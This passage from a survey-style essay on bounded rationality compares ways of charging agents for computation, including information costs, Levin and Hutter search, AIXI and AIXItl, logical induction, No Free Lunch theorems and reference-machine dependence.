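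A slightly different rule about costs reverses the result. In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein required that an automaton revisit every state infinitely often, because players would eventually drop any state that wasn't revisited. This rules out the opening punishment, and steady cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Hernández and Solan (2014) find in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* that the full range of equilibrium payoffs returns if memory is costly and players can use mixed automata. In the evolutionary simulations of *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma*, cooperation breaks down when automata are penalized for being large, but not when they are penalized for switching states often. Whether players will cooperate therefore can't be predicted from the fact that memory is costly alone.

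### Paying for information

Ortega and Braun measure computation by how much it changes the probabilities of the agent's options, so they don't have to choose between time, memory and states. The agent starts with a default policy p0, which gives the probability of each option before it thinks, and deliberation changes p0 into a new policy p. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that reaching a less probable set costs more. Only a logarithm satisfies these conditions, so picking one option out of eight equally likely ones costs three times as much as picking one out of two.

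The agent then chooses p to maximise

Σ p(x)·U(x) − (1/β)·D(p‖p0), where D(p‖p0) = Σ p(x)·log[p(x)/p0(x)]

The quantity D is the *relative entropy*, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from the default. If D is computed with natural logarithms, dividing it by log 2 converts it to bits. The larger the parameter β, the smaller the penalty for deliberation.

The solution is

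p*(x) = p0(x)·e^(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x)·e^(βU(x))

To derive it, take the logarithm of p*(x), which gives log p0(x) + βU(x) − log Z. Substituting this into D(p‖p*) and rearranging turns the agent's objective into

(1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·D(p‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when p = p*, so p* is the unique best policy. As β grows, p* concentrates on the options with the highest utility, and as β goes to 0, p* approaches the default.

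Suppose option A has utility 1 and option B has utility 0. The table shows the best policy for two values of β, first with an even default and then with a default that favours B. The net value is expected utility minus the cost of information.

| Default probability of A | β | Best probability of A | Information used | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 bits | 0.86 |
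| 0.1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 bits | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.94 | 2.82 bits | 0.55 |

When β is 1, the default largely determines the agent's choice, so an agent that starts out favouring B usually chooses B. When β is 5, both agents nearly always choose A, but the one that starts out favouring B uses three times as much computation to do so.

*Rational inattention*, an approach that economists trace to Christopher Sims, uses the same measure to model people who can't take in everything around them. In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) explains that when the agent faces many possible states of the world, the cost depends on the *mutual information* between state and action, which is how much the action reveals about the state on average. The default is then the agent's average behaviour across states. The optimisation determines this default, so the modeller doesn't have to choose it, but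 it depends on the environment and generally changes when the frequencies of the states change.

The agent can also have a fixed limit on D instead of a fixed cost per unit of D. Bhandari shows that maximising expected utility under this limit leads to the same exponential rule, with 1/β as the marginal value of relaxing the limit. With an even default and a fixed cost given by β = 1, doubling A's utility raises the probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.88, whereas an agent limited to 0.16 bits stays at 0.73 whatever the stakes. A value of β estimated in one task may therefore be wrong in another, even on the same machine.

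### What a bit leaves out

In effect, the exponential rule reduces the machine to one number, β, and a starting default. Because the rule doesn't mention a machine explicitly, it may look more general than bounded optimality, and Bhandari claims that it applies equally to a person and to a machine running a policy of limited capacity. But that capacity still depends on the particular person or machine. Ortega and Braun argue from physics that fixing one bit of information takes a certain amount of work, and they use different conversion factors between bits and energy for a molecule in a box, a coin, a door and a train.

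A single value of β is not enough when problems differ in difficulty. If the default gives both answers equal probability, the answer to a yes-or-no question takes at most one bit, so at β = 5 it never costs more than about 0.14. That limit is the same for finding out whether a number is odd, which requires only a look at its last digit, and for finding out whether White can force a win on an n × n chessboard, which takes exponential time in the worst case. This measure of cost would also make the primality bet attractive however large the number was, even though computing the answer could cost far more than the prize.

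*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that this gap can appear in very small decision problems. An agent knows the process that generates a signal but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state of the world. Unless one action is best in every state, no polynomial-time program can always choose the best action, assuming that P differs from PP. The class PP includes the problem of deciding whether most assignments of true and false satisfy a logical formula. Liu's proof builds such a formula into the process, so the best action after a certain signal reveals the answer. Only two signals are possible, so the action carries at most one bit about the state.

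Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily help. Liu proves that the task remains intractable, assuming P differs from NP, if the program must do better than ignoring the signal by some guaranteed proportion after every possible signal. Random sampling does work if the program may occasionally fail and the number of possible signals has a known polynomial bound. Since these results are stated in terms of polynomial time, they hold for all the machines covered by the invariance thesis. The difficulty that information prices leave out therefore depends less on the machine than the prices do.

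Defenders can reply that β should reflect how hard the problem is. Ortega and Braun interpret β as the number of options the agent samples before taking the best one. They prove that the difference between this procedure and the exponential rule shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. With few samples, the difference can be large. In the two-option example, one random draw picks A with probability 0.5, while the rule with β = 1 picks it with probability 0.73. With five draws and β = 5, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.99.

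On this reading, a faster machine has a larger β because it can examine more options in the same time. But the agent must also evaluate each option, and recognising the right answer to a question about primality may take as much work as finding it. The modeller then needs a different β for each kind of problem, and must know how many steps the problem takes on the given machine in order to choose β. Ortega and Braun left for future work the connection between their information costs and the time and memory that algorithms use.

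*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes bounded rationality more generally, as a trade-off between expected utility and a processing cost C(p, p0), of which relative entropy is one example. But a cost that depends only on the policies p and p0 is the same for an easy calculation and a hard one if both change the probabilities in the same way. To account for the difference, the modeller has to include the program and its running time, as Halpern and Pass do, and those depend on the machine.

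## The view that an agent should match every efficient program

Some theorists require an agent to do about as well, over time, as every program in a broad class, rather than to be the best program on one machine. The class might be all programs that run in polynomial time. If the class is the same on every reasonable machine, the standard may not depend on the machine either. But the agent may be far slower than the programs it is compared with, or may take an extremely long time to match their performance.

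### Program length and the reference machine

Several of these constructions run many programs side by side and give the shorter ones more time or more weight. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so theorists fix a universal computer U, the *reference machine*, and measure all lengths on it. The length of a program p in bits is l(p). The *Kolmogorov complexity* K_U(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x.

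By the *invariance theorem*, changing the reference machine changes this number by at most a constant. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The theorem holds because some program, called an interpreter, makes U imitate V. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x makes U output x too, so c is the interpreter's length. The theorem is about program length, whereas the invariance thesis in complexity theory is about running time and memory.

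A 1,000-bit interpreter hardly matters for a string whose shortest program has a billion bits, but it is 20 times as long as a 50-bit shortest program. The effect is larger when the length appears in an exponent. If a construction gives each program p a share of 2^(−l(p)), c extra bits divide that share by 2^c.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. The task is to find a y such that g(y) = x, where g is quick to compute. In factoring, for example, y is a pair of numbers and g multiplies them. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

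1. In phase i, run every program p shorter than i bits for 2^i · 2^(−l(p)) steps.
2. Check each output y by computing g(y).
3. Stop at the first correct answer, or start phase i + 1 if there is none.

Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. In phase 20 it gets 2^20 · 2^(−10) = 1,024 steps, which is enough. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, the shares 2^(−l(p)) add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. All 20 phases therefore take at most about 2.1 million steps, roughly 2,100 times what the 10-bit program needs by itself.

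In general, Levin search is slower than any program p by a factor of about 2^l(p), where p's time includes checking its answer. The factor doesn't depend on the input, so no program can have a better growth rate than Levin search unless checking is slower than solving. This holds for factoring even though nobody knows the fastest factoring program. Orton's objection that a general theory of limited agents would have to settle such questions doesn't apply to this guarantee, because Levin search can be optimal up to a constant factor without anyone knowing how fast it is.

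The same reasoning shows that two searches can differ by only a constant factor and still differ greatly in speed. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi describe a simpler schedule that gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on, so the k-th program runs about 2^k times slower than it would alone. Hutter points out that this schedule is slower than the phased search by at most a constant factor, because the phased search is itself one of the programs on the list. Li and Vitányi had suggested that the phased search was asymptotically better. Hutter still recommends the phased search in practice because the constant is large.

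Levin search's guarantee compares it with programs that run on the same machine. Changing the reference machine can change the factor 2^l(p) in that guarantee by a factor of up to 2^c, where c is the length of the interpreter. The guarantee keeps the same form, but the slowdown it allows may be very different.

### Hutter's search through proofs

Many problems have no quick way to check a solution. For example, checking a proposed product of two matrices may take about as long as computing it. Hutter's algorithm avoids the need for a quick check by searching for proofs that a program is correct. It applies to what *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) calls well-defined problems, whose solutions can be formally proved correct and whose time bounds are provably quick to compute.

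The algorithm starts from any program p* that solves the problem, however slow, and runs three processes in parallel:

- Process A takes 10 per cent of the time and goes through all possible proofs in order. Whenever it finds a proof that a program p computes the same function as p* within a time bound t_p, it adds the pair to a list.
- Process B takes another 10 per cent and computes the listed time bounds for the current input x. It gives each pair a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)), as in Levin search.
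- Process C takes the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest known time bound for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4, 8 and so on, switching programs whenever B has found a better one.

Hutter proves that, for every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_(t_p)(x) + c_p

where time_(t_p)(x) is the time needed to compute the bound itself, and d_p and c_p depend on p but not on the input.

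The 5 comes from the same doubling trick that produced the factor of 4 in Russell and Subramanian's universal program. Once process C has the right program, it may have to wait for a run of nearly 2·t_p steps before the program can finish, and its earlier runs together take nearly 2·t_p more. C therefore needs about 4·t_p steps, but it gets only 80 per cent of the time, so the total is about 5·t_p. Giving C a larger share can reduce the factor to just above 4, but it increases the other two constants.

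The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. Volker Strassen found one that takes about a constant times n^2.81 steps. If there is a provably correct method that takes d·n² log n steps for some constant d, Hutter's algorithm runs in about 5d·n² log n steps on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered that method.

"Large enough" is a severe condition because the constant c_p grows in proportion to 2^L · L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, c_p is more than 10^300 steps, so the factor of 5 describes the running time only for computations much longer than any that could take place in the visible universe. A designer who needs many answers can at least save the results of the proof search to avoid repeating it for later inputs.

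Blum's problems without a fastest program don't contradict the theorem, because the algorithm ignores programs without a proof of correctness. In Blum's theorem, each faster program has to store more facts. Hutter shows, by contrast, that starting the construction from the shortest program that provably solves the problem gives a program only a constant number of bits longer, with the same time guarantee. Among provable programs, longer code can therefore improve the growth rate of particular methods, but not the best growth rate available.

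The algorithm competes with every provably correct program, but it is not provably correct itself. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that a formal proof of its correctness would also prove that the proof system is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof within the system.

### From problem solvers to agents

An agent doesn't receive a formal specification of its problem. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) proposes AIXI, an idealised agent for unknown environments. In each cycle, AIXI outputs an action and receives an input that includes a reward. It considers every program q that could have produced its inputs so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−l(q)), where l(q) is the length of q in bits. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly,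 although one can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, without being able to determine when it has settled.

A first attempt at a computable version limits the environment programs to l bits and t steps. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows why this achieves little. In chess, the resulting agent is better than any brute-force search that takes time t, but it needs 2^l times as long, and brute-force search in a reasonable time plays very poor chess.

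*AIXItl* puts the limits on the agent's own candidate programs instead. Each candidate must output an action together with a claimed value, which is an estimate of its future reward. The agent works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it goes through every string of length l_P as a possible proof. It keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the claimed value never exceeds the reward the program can expect under AIXI's weighting.
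2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all remaining programs for at most t steps each, and sets the claimed value of any late one to 0.
4. It takes the action with the highest claimed value, receives the next input and returns to step 3.

By the theorem, AIXItl's claimed value after any history is at least as high as that of any program within these three limits. Preparation takes time proportional to l_P² · 2^(l_P), and each cycle takes time proportional to 2^l · t. With l = 100, the factor 2^l is about 10^30. To cover every program that fits on the 8-megabyte computer in Russell and Subramanian's chess example, the factor would have to be 2^(2^26).

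The guarantee also covers only the values that programs claim, not the rewards they earn. A chess program might play superbly using rules of thumb for which nobody can prove a value. To qualify, it would have to claim a value it could justify, perhaps 0, and AIXItl could then ignore its moves. Hutter doubts that good decisions are ever completely separate from their justification, but concedes that it may be impossible to turn the justification into a provable estimate in reasonable time. He also notes that a program may have to continue a plan that another program began, which is hard in the middle of a chess game. The values also depend on the reference machine, and a badly chosen one can distort AIXI's behaviour.

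### What the constants may depend on

These results differ in what the theorist must fix before seeing the rival program.

| Fixed before the rival | Example | What it allows one to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The factor and the threshold | Worst-case ABO as Russell and Subramanian define it; AIXItl against programs within its limits | One stated amount of extra time is enough against every rival, from a stated point onwards |
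| Only the factor | Hutter's algorithm, when time bounds are quick to compute | One factor is eventually enough against each rival, but some rivals stay ahead for longer than others |
| Neither | Levin search | No rival has a better growth rate, but no single factor is enough against all of them |

A designer would prefer to fix both the factor and the threshold, since the factor determines how much faster a machine to buy and the threshold determines when the comparison begins. Such a guarantee is easiest to obtain against a finite class of rival programs, as in AIXItl. If the number of rivals is unlimited, stored tables of answers can make the guarantee unattainable, as they can for worst-case ABO.

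That problem goes away if the threshold depends on the rival. Hutter's threshold grows with the length of the proof about the rival, so a rival with a larger table can outperform the agent for longer.

If the factor may also depend on the rival, the guarantee can hold even when there is an endless sequence of programs, each faster than the last by a larger factor. But often a single factor works for every rival. If some program p is within a factor k of every rival, Levin search is within a factor of about k · 2^l(p) of every rival, provided that checking takes no longer than solving.

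### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Savage's example of a person betting on a remote digit of π raised the problem of how to be uncertain about something one could calculate. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic and a consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of a consequence as of its premises. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires only that no efficient program can make unlimited profit by betting against the reasoner's beliefs while risking a limited amount.

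Each day, a theorem prover publishes more theorems and the reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language. This probability is the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A *trader* is a program that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell shares. It *exploits* the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of truth values compatible with the theorems published so far.

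The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader whose running time is polynomial in n exploits the reasoner. Suppose the reasoner kept assigning a probability of 30 per cent to each sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7". If sevens make up a tenth of the digits, a trader that sold one share in each sentence for 30 cents would gain 20 cents a share on average. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion therefore learns to assign about 10 per cent, as long as no efficient program can predict the digits better.

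The main theorem is that a computable reasoner of this kind exists for every such theorem prover. The construction combines all polynomial-time traders into one "trading firm", in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b). On day n, a "market maker" searches for prices at which the firm's orders can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1.

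This also limits what each member of the firm can gain. The other members can lose at most $2 between them, so any one trader's weighted gain is less than $3 and its unweighted gain is less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 20 with a budget of $10, the limit is about $3.2 billion. The limit grows exponentially with the trader's place in the list, much as the factor in Levin search grows with a program's length.

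Although its definition is short, the criterion rules out a great deal. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list 12 properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a reasoner about logic. They designed their reasoner only to be computable and hard to exploit. The other ten properties follow from these two, including good calibration and trust in its own future beliefs.

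Polynomial time isn't essential to these proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it because polynomial-time programs are convenient to combine, and they say that a stricter limit such as O(n²) would give a "dumber" reasoner that runs faster. The choice does matter for robustness, because all reasonable machines have the same polynomial-time traders but not the same quadratic ones.

Even when "efficient" means polynomial-time, only the criterion is independent of the machine. The traders can be listed in a different order on another reference machine, which changes the early prices and the limits on each trader's gain. The reasoner has to withstand every polynomial-time trader, but the criterion sets no time limit for the reasoner itself, and the market maker finds its prices by brute force.

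### Decisions and estimates

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces a new decision each day, picks an option and estimates its reward. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for it. The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed the rewards it receives, on average and in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must have followed its recommendations often enough to find that the rewards fell short of the promises.

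Suppose each day the agent can take either a guaranteed reward of 0.2 or a bet that pays 1 if a remote digit of π is a 7. If no hypothesis in the class can predict the digits, the agent comes to value the bet at 0.1 and takes the guaranteed reward nearly every day. The agent occasionally tests a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.5 from the bet, but that hypothesis's record gets steadily worse.

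Their existence theorem gives the agent a time limit close to that of its rivals. If a program can list the hypotheses and each takes O(g(t)) time on day t, some agent satisfies both conditions in O(g(t)·q(t)) time, where q may grow as slowly as the designer likes. As with logical induction, the class of rivals is the same on all reasonable machines if it contains every polynomial-time hypothesis, but it depends on the machine if g is a particular polynomial such as t².

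Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, ask for the best guess at an answer that is too hard to compute. Let f(x) be the answer to a question x, drawn from a given distribution over questions of size n. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(n)

where ε may depend on Q but must vanish, in a sense they define precisely, as n grows. In cryptography, for instance, there are yes-or-no questions that researchers believe no efficient program can answer better than by chance. If they are right, always guessing 1/2 is an optimal estimate, with an expected squared error of 0.25.

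Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist for a very wide range of problems if programs may consult a short string of advice for each input size. They also prove that optimal estimators exist for programs without advice, for certain problems in which a program can generate random questions together with their answers.

Here the optimal estimator P belongs to the same class as the estimators it is compared with, so this criterion is the most robust of the three to a change of machine. A translation of P for another reasonable machine still runs in polynomial time and gives the same estimates. The other estimators' estimates don't change either, so P stays optimal. But the definition includes a distribution over questions, and changing that distribution can make a different estimator optimal.

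### Counting the agent's own work

More recent research tries to describe agents whose computation is limited from the outset. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) measures description length on a fixed reference machine, and effort by the work done by the system under study. The system's *least work* on a task is the smallest amount of work it needs to reach a given level of performance with at most λ bits of additional information.

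In one of his examples, a system looks for the only acceptable string of n bits by testing candidates one at a time. If the acceptable string is tested last, the search takes 2^n tests without a hint and 2^(n−λ) with a hint that gives the string's first λ bits. With n = 30, a 10-bit hint reduces the search from about a billion tests to about a million.

Sunehag defines *depth* as the least work needed when the allowance is the length of the shortest description of an acceptable answer, plus a small margin. By the invariance theorem, a new reference machine changes that length, and therefore the allowance, by at most a constant. But in a search like this one, a difference of 10 bits changes the depth by a factor of 1,024.

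Sunehag objects that AIXI ignores the agent's computation. An environment with a short description gets a high weight even if predicting it takes an enormous amount of computation, and nothing in AIXI favours saving the results. His work-bounded agent is a fixed system with a changing store of programs, data and unfinished calculations. Reading observations, deciding what to compute and updating the store all count towards its work limit.

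What such an agent stores can matter more than a constant-factor difference in speed. For example, in a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1, suppose every cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own at each step and keeps the remainder after division by 2. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of 2, the intermediate terms cancel, so a short stored program can add just the starting values of that cell and the cell 1,024 places to its right. If the program has to move along the row to reach the second cell, its work grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the simulation's work grows with the square of that number.

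Sunehag also gives a finite procedure for finding such routines. It tries every routine up to a given length on a fixed set of training tasks, alternating each routine with an exhaustive method that is certain to finish. It then keeps the routine that needed the least total work, including the work of checking answers. This routine is at least as good as any other candidate on those tasks, exactly and not just asymptotically, with no hidden constant. The number of candidates still grows exponentially with length, as it does for AIXItl, but the agent runs the search once instead of in every cycle. However, the result does not guarantee any saving on tasks after training.

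He does not require that one system be best overall. One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other can, with no more work. If one is better with a small budget and the other with a large one, neither dominates.

### Guarantees that arrive too late

The main objection to requiring an agent to match every efficient program is that the guarantee may never affect an agent with a finite life. Logical induction is the clearest example. A reasoner that satisfies the logical induction criterion would still satisfy it if the reasoner's probabilities on the first billion days were replaced with arbitrary ones, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in finitely many days. An agent that operates for less than a billion days could therefore hold absurd beliefs throughout and still count as rational. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically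 interesting but ultimately impractical", saying that it uses resources inefficiently and has poor convergence bounds.

Hutter similarly warns that big-O notation can be severely misleading about constants, since 10^42 counts as O(1). He calls his own bounds for c_p and d_p "tremendous".

Defenders can reply that these results specify targets, not designs. A reasoner that prices those sentences about π at 30 cents forever is mistaken, whatever machine it runs on, and the criterion explains why. Theorists can use such a standard to reject methods that would fail even with unlimited time. It may also lead to practical methods. Levin search has a huge constant, yet Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues used adapted versions to solve difficult machine-learning problems. Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could reduce the constants in his algorithm, and that a form of proof that is much quicker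 to check might even reduce them to their logarithms.

This reply is convincing for a theorist who wants to know what counts as good reasoning. It is less help to an engineer choosing between two programs for one chip, since both or neither may meet the criterion, however they perform over the next ten years. A result with a stated factor, such as Russell and Subramanian's factor of 4 for unknown deadlines, covers fewer programs but applies to performance within those ten years. Hutter ended his paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are fast or slow at practical sizes. He wrote that Levin search, matrix multiplication and his own algorithm all suggested slow ones, though perhaps only because nobody had yet managed to do better.

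## Whether dependence on the environment can be removed

The best program can change with the environment even when the machine stays the same. When the three rules again run at normal speed and the deadline always falls at 8 seconds, r3 earns 0.7 and the sequence r1 r2 earns 0.5. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, r3 earns 0.21 and r1 r2 earns 0.25.

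All four views face this problem, because each needs a set of environments, weights on them, or both. Theorists have tried to avoid dependence on local conditions by using no weights, equal weights, or weights derived from program length.

### Judging by the worst case

A worst-case standard needs no probabilities. Suppose the designer of the three-rule agent knows only that the deadline will be between 2 and 10 seconds. The table compares four programs. A program's *regret* at a given deadline is how much less it earns than the best program for that deadline.

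| Program | Deadline of 8 seconds | Uniform on 0 to 10 seconds | Lowest reward, 2 to 10 seconds | Largest regret, 2 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| r2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| r3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| r1 r2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A designer who maximises the lowest reward must start with r1, because every other rule earns nothing if the deadline falls at 2 seconds. But this standard ranks r1 alone as highly as r1 r2, even though r1 r2 is never worse and is often better. A designer who uses the other worst-case standard in the table, minimising the largest regret, chooses r2.

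Each standard still depends on which environments are in the set. If the deadline might also fall at 1 second, every program has a lowest reward of 0, so the lowest-reward standard no longer distinguishes between them. The regret column stays the same, since no program could have earned anything by then.

Worst-case standards also leave out how common each environment is. If 99 deadlines in 100 fall at 8 seconds and the other falls at 2, r3 earns 0.693 on average and r1 r2 earns 0.497. A designer who maximizes the lowest reward would choose r1 r2, giving up 28 per cent of the achievable average to protect against one case in a hundred. That may be sensible for a reactor controller, but hardly for a mail sorter.

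### Giving every problem the same weight

Treating all problems as equally likely may look like the neutral choice. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for search algorithms it leaves nothing to choose. In their setting, a problem is a function f that assigns a cost to each point in a search space. An algorithm looks at the points it has already tried and their costs, and picks a new point. For any two algorithms a1 and a2,

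Σ over f of P(d | f, m, a1) = Σ over f of P(d | f, m, a2)

where d is the list of costs found in m evaluations. Any measure of performance that depends only on d therefore has the same average for both. Hill climbing does no better than hill descending at finding a maximum, and neither does better than random search.

A case with three boxes shows why. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Whichever box the searcher opens first contains a prize in four of the eight. Whatever the searcher finds there, each remaining box contains a prize in half of the arrangements still possible. After two boxes, every search strategy has found at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. The contents of one box carry no information about the others, so the searcher cannot use them to make a better choice of the next box.

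The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The search space and the set of possible costs are finite, as they are on a digital computer.
- All functions have equal weight, although some other weightings give the same result.
- Only distinct evaluations count, so an algorithm pays nothing for returning to a point it has already tried.
- Performance depends only on the costs found, and running time is outside the theorem's scope.

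The assumption about weights has attracted the most criticism. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, under a later, sharpened version of the theorem, all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that rearranging the costs among the points of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. Few sets have this property. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements do. With ten boxes, only 2,047 of about 10^308 do.

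Igel and Toussaint add that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. For example, neighbouring points on a map of altitudes usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would destroy this pattern. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that algorithms that revisit points also break the condition for a tie.

Wolpert and Macready accept that real problems have structure, but reply that this alone doesn't justify choosing any particular algorithm. The designer has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. They write an algorithm's performance as a sum over problems f, where each term is the chance of a good result on f times the probability of f, so an algorithm does well when it suits the likely problems. Escaping the theorem therefore requires information about the environment, which weighting all problems equally was supposed to make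 unnecessary.

For agents with deadlines, the assumption about running time matters just as much. Suppose one algorithm spends a millisecond on each evaluation, and another spends two because it calculates where to look next. In one second the first tries 1,000 points and the second tries 500. Averaged over all functions, each new point is equally promising, so the first algorithm is better. Some programs therefore still do better than others when all functions have equal weight, but the best is whichever spends the least time calculating where to look next on its particular machine, and few designers would want that result.

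Algorithms with equal average performance can also differ in the worst case. Wolpert and Macready show that one algorithm may beat another badly on some function and never lose badly to it on any function, provided that it loses slightly on many more functions. They describe the understanding of such comparisons as extremely preliminary.

### Giving simple environments more weight

AIXI, an idealised agent, avoids the tie by giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. Program length depends on the reference machine, but this has a limited effect on prediction. A predictor that uses such weights on a computable sequence of bits makes at most a fixed multiple of as many errors as there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence. Changing the reference machine changes this limit only by a constant.

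Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts. They use two contrived reference machines. One machine defines the *indifference prior*, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Every program for this machine must begin with m extra bits. If bit t is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two available actions at step t before passing the choice to the environment. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so both choices are equally likely to reach the environment as action 0. The agent therefore expects the same rewards whatever it does, and every policy is optimal.

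Their *dogmatic prior* is more troubling, because it can make an agent follow almost any rule. Let π be a computable policy such as "do nothing", and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture of environments, ξ, as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever. The new weights are

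ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent obeys π, both parts predict the same observations, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent assigns ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε) throughout.

With ε = 0.01, that probability is about 99 per cent. Deviating from π then has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. If following π has an expected value above 0.01, it is the agent's only optimal choice. The agent therefore never deviates and never learns that the threat is false.

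A dogmatic agent can do worse than chance. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π it follows gets one bit in three right. It then earns a third of the possible reward, while random guessing would earn half. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment can't deter it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, from taking any action.

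These constructions also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine. With a different reference machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

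The last result applies to bounded optimality. If E is the class of all computable environments with universal weights, then V(l, M, E) is the Legg-Hutter intelligence of program l on machine M. For any program that M can run, a theorist can choose a reference machine that makes that program optimal, or as nearly optimal as desired. Universal weights therefore replace dependence on the environment with dependence on the reference machine, which is not the machine the agent runs on.

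A theorist might drop the weights and require only *Pareto optimality*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard with any reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too. If a rival policy behaves differently from a policy π, there is a history after which the two choose different actions. We can build an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in this environment, so it does not improve on π everywhere. The environment needs only finitely many states, so the standard excludes no policy even in much smaller classes of environments.

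### The search for a natural reference machine

One objection is that nobody would choose such strange machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural and suggest that these bad examples could guide a search for natural ones, but it has proved difficult to define "natural".

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* begins with an example of the problem. A million coin tosses produce a string s. On an ordinary universal computer, s almost certainly has no short program, and its probability under the universal weights is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer outputs s when its input is 0, and when its input is a 1 followed by a program for the ordinary computer, it runs that program. This computer is also universal, but on it s has a probability of at least one half.

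Müller noticed that the odd computer can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one. He therefore proposed weighting computers by how easily others imitate them. After reading one bit of input, a computer processes the rest as some other computer would, so a stream of random bits produces a random walk from computer to computer. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each computer would be a natural weight for that computer.

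Müller proved that the walk over all universal computers has no stable weights. There is an endless chain of computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1 along the chain, so the walk may enter the chain and never leave. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable weights, and averaging over them removes part of the arbitrariness. But relabelling all the outputs of such a set gives another set that is equally natural.

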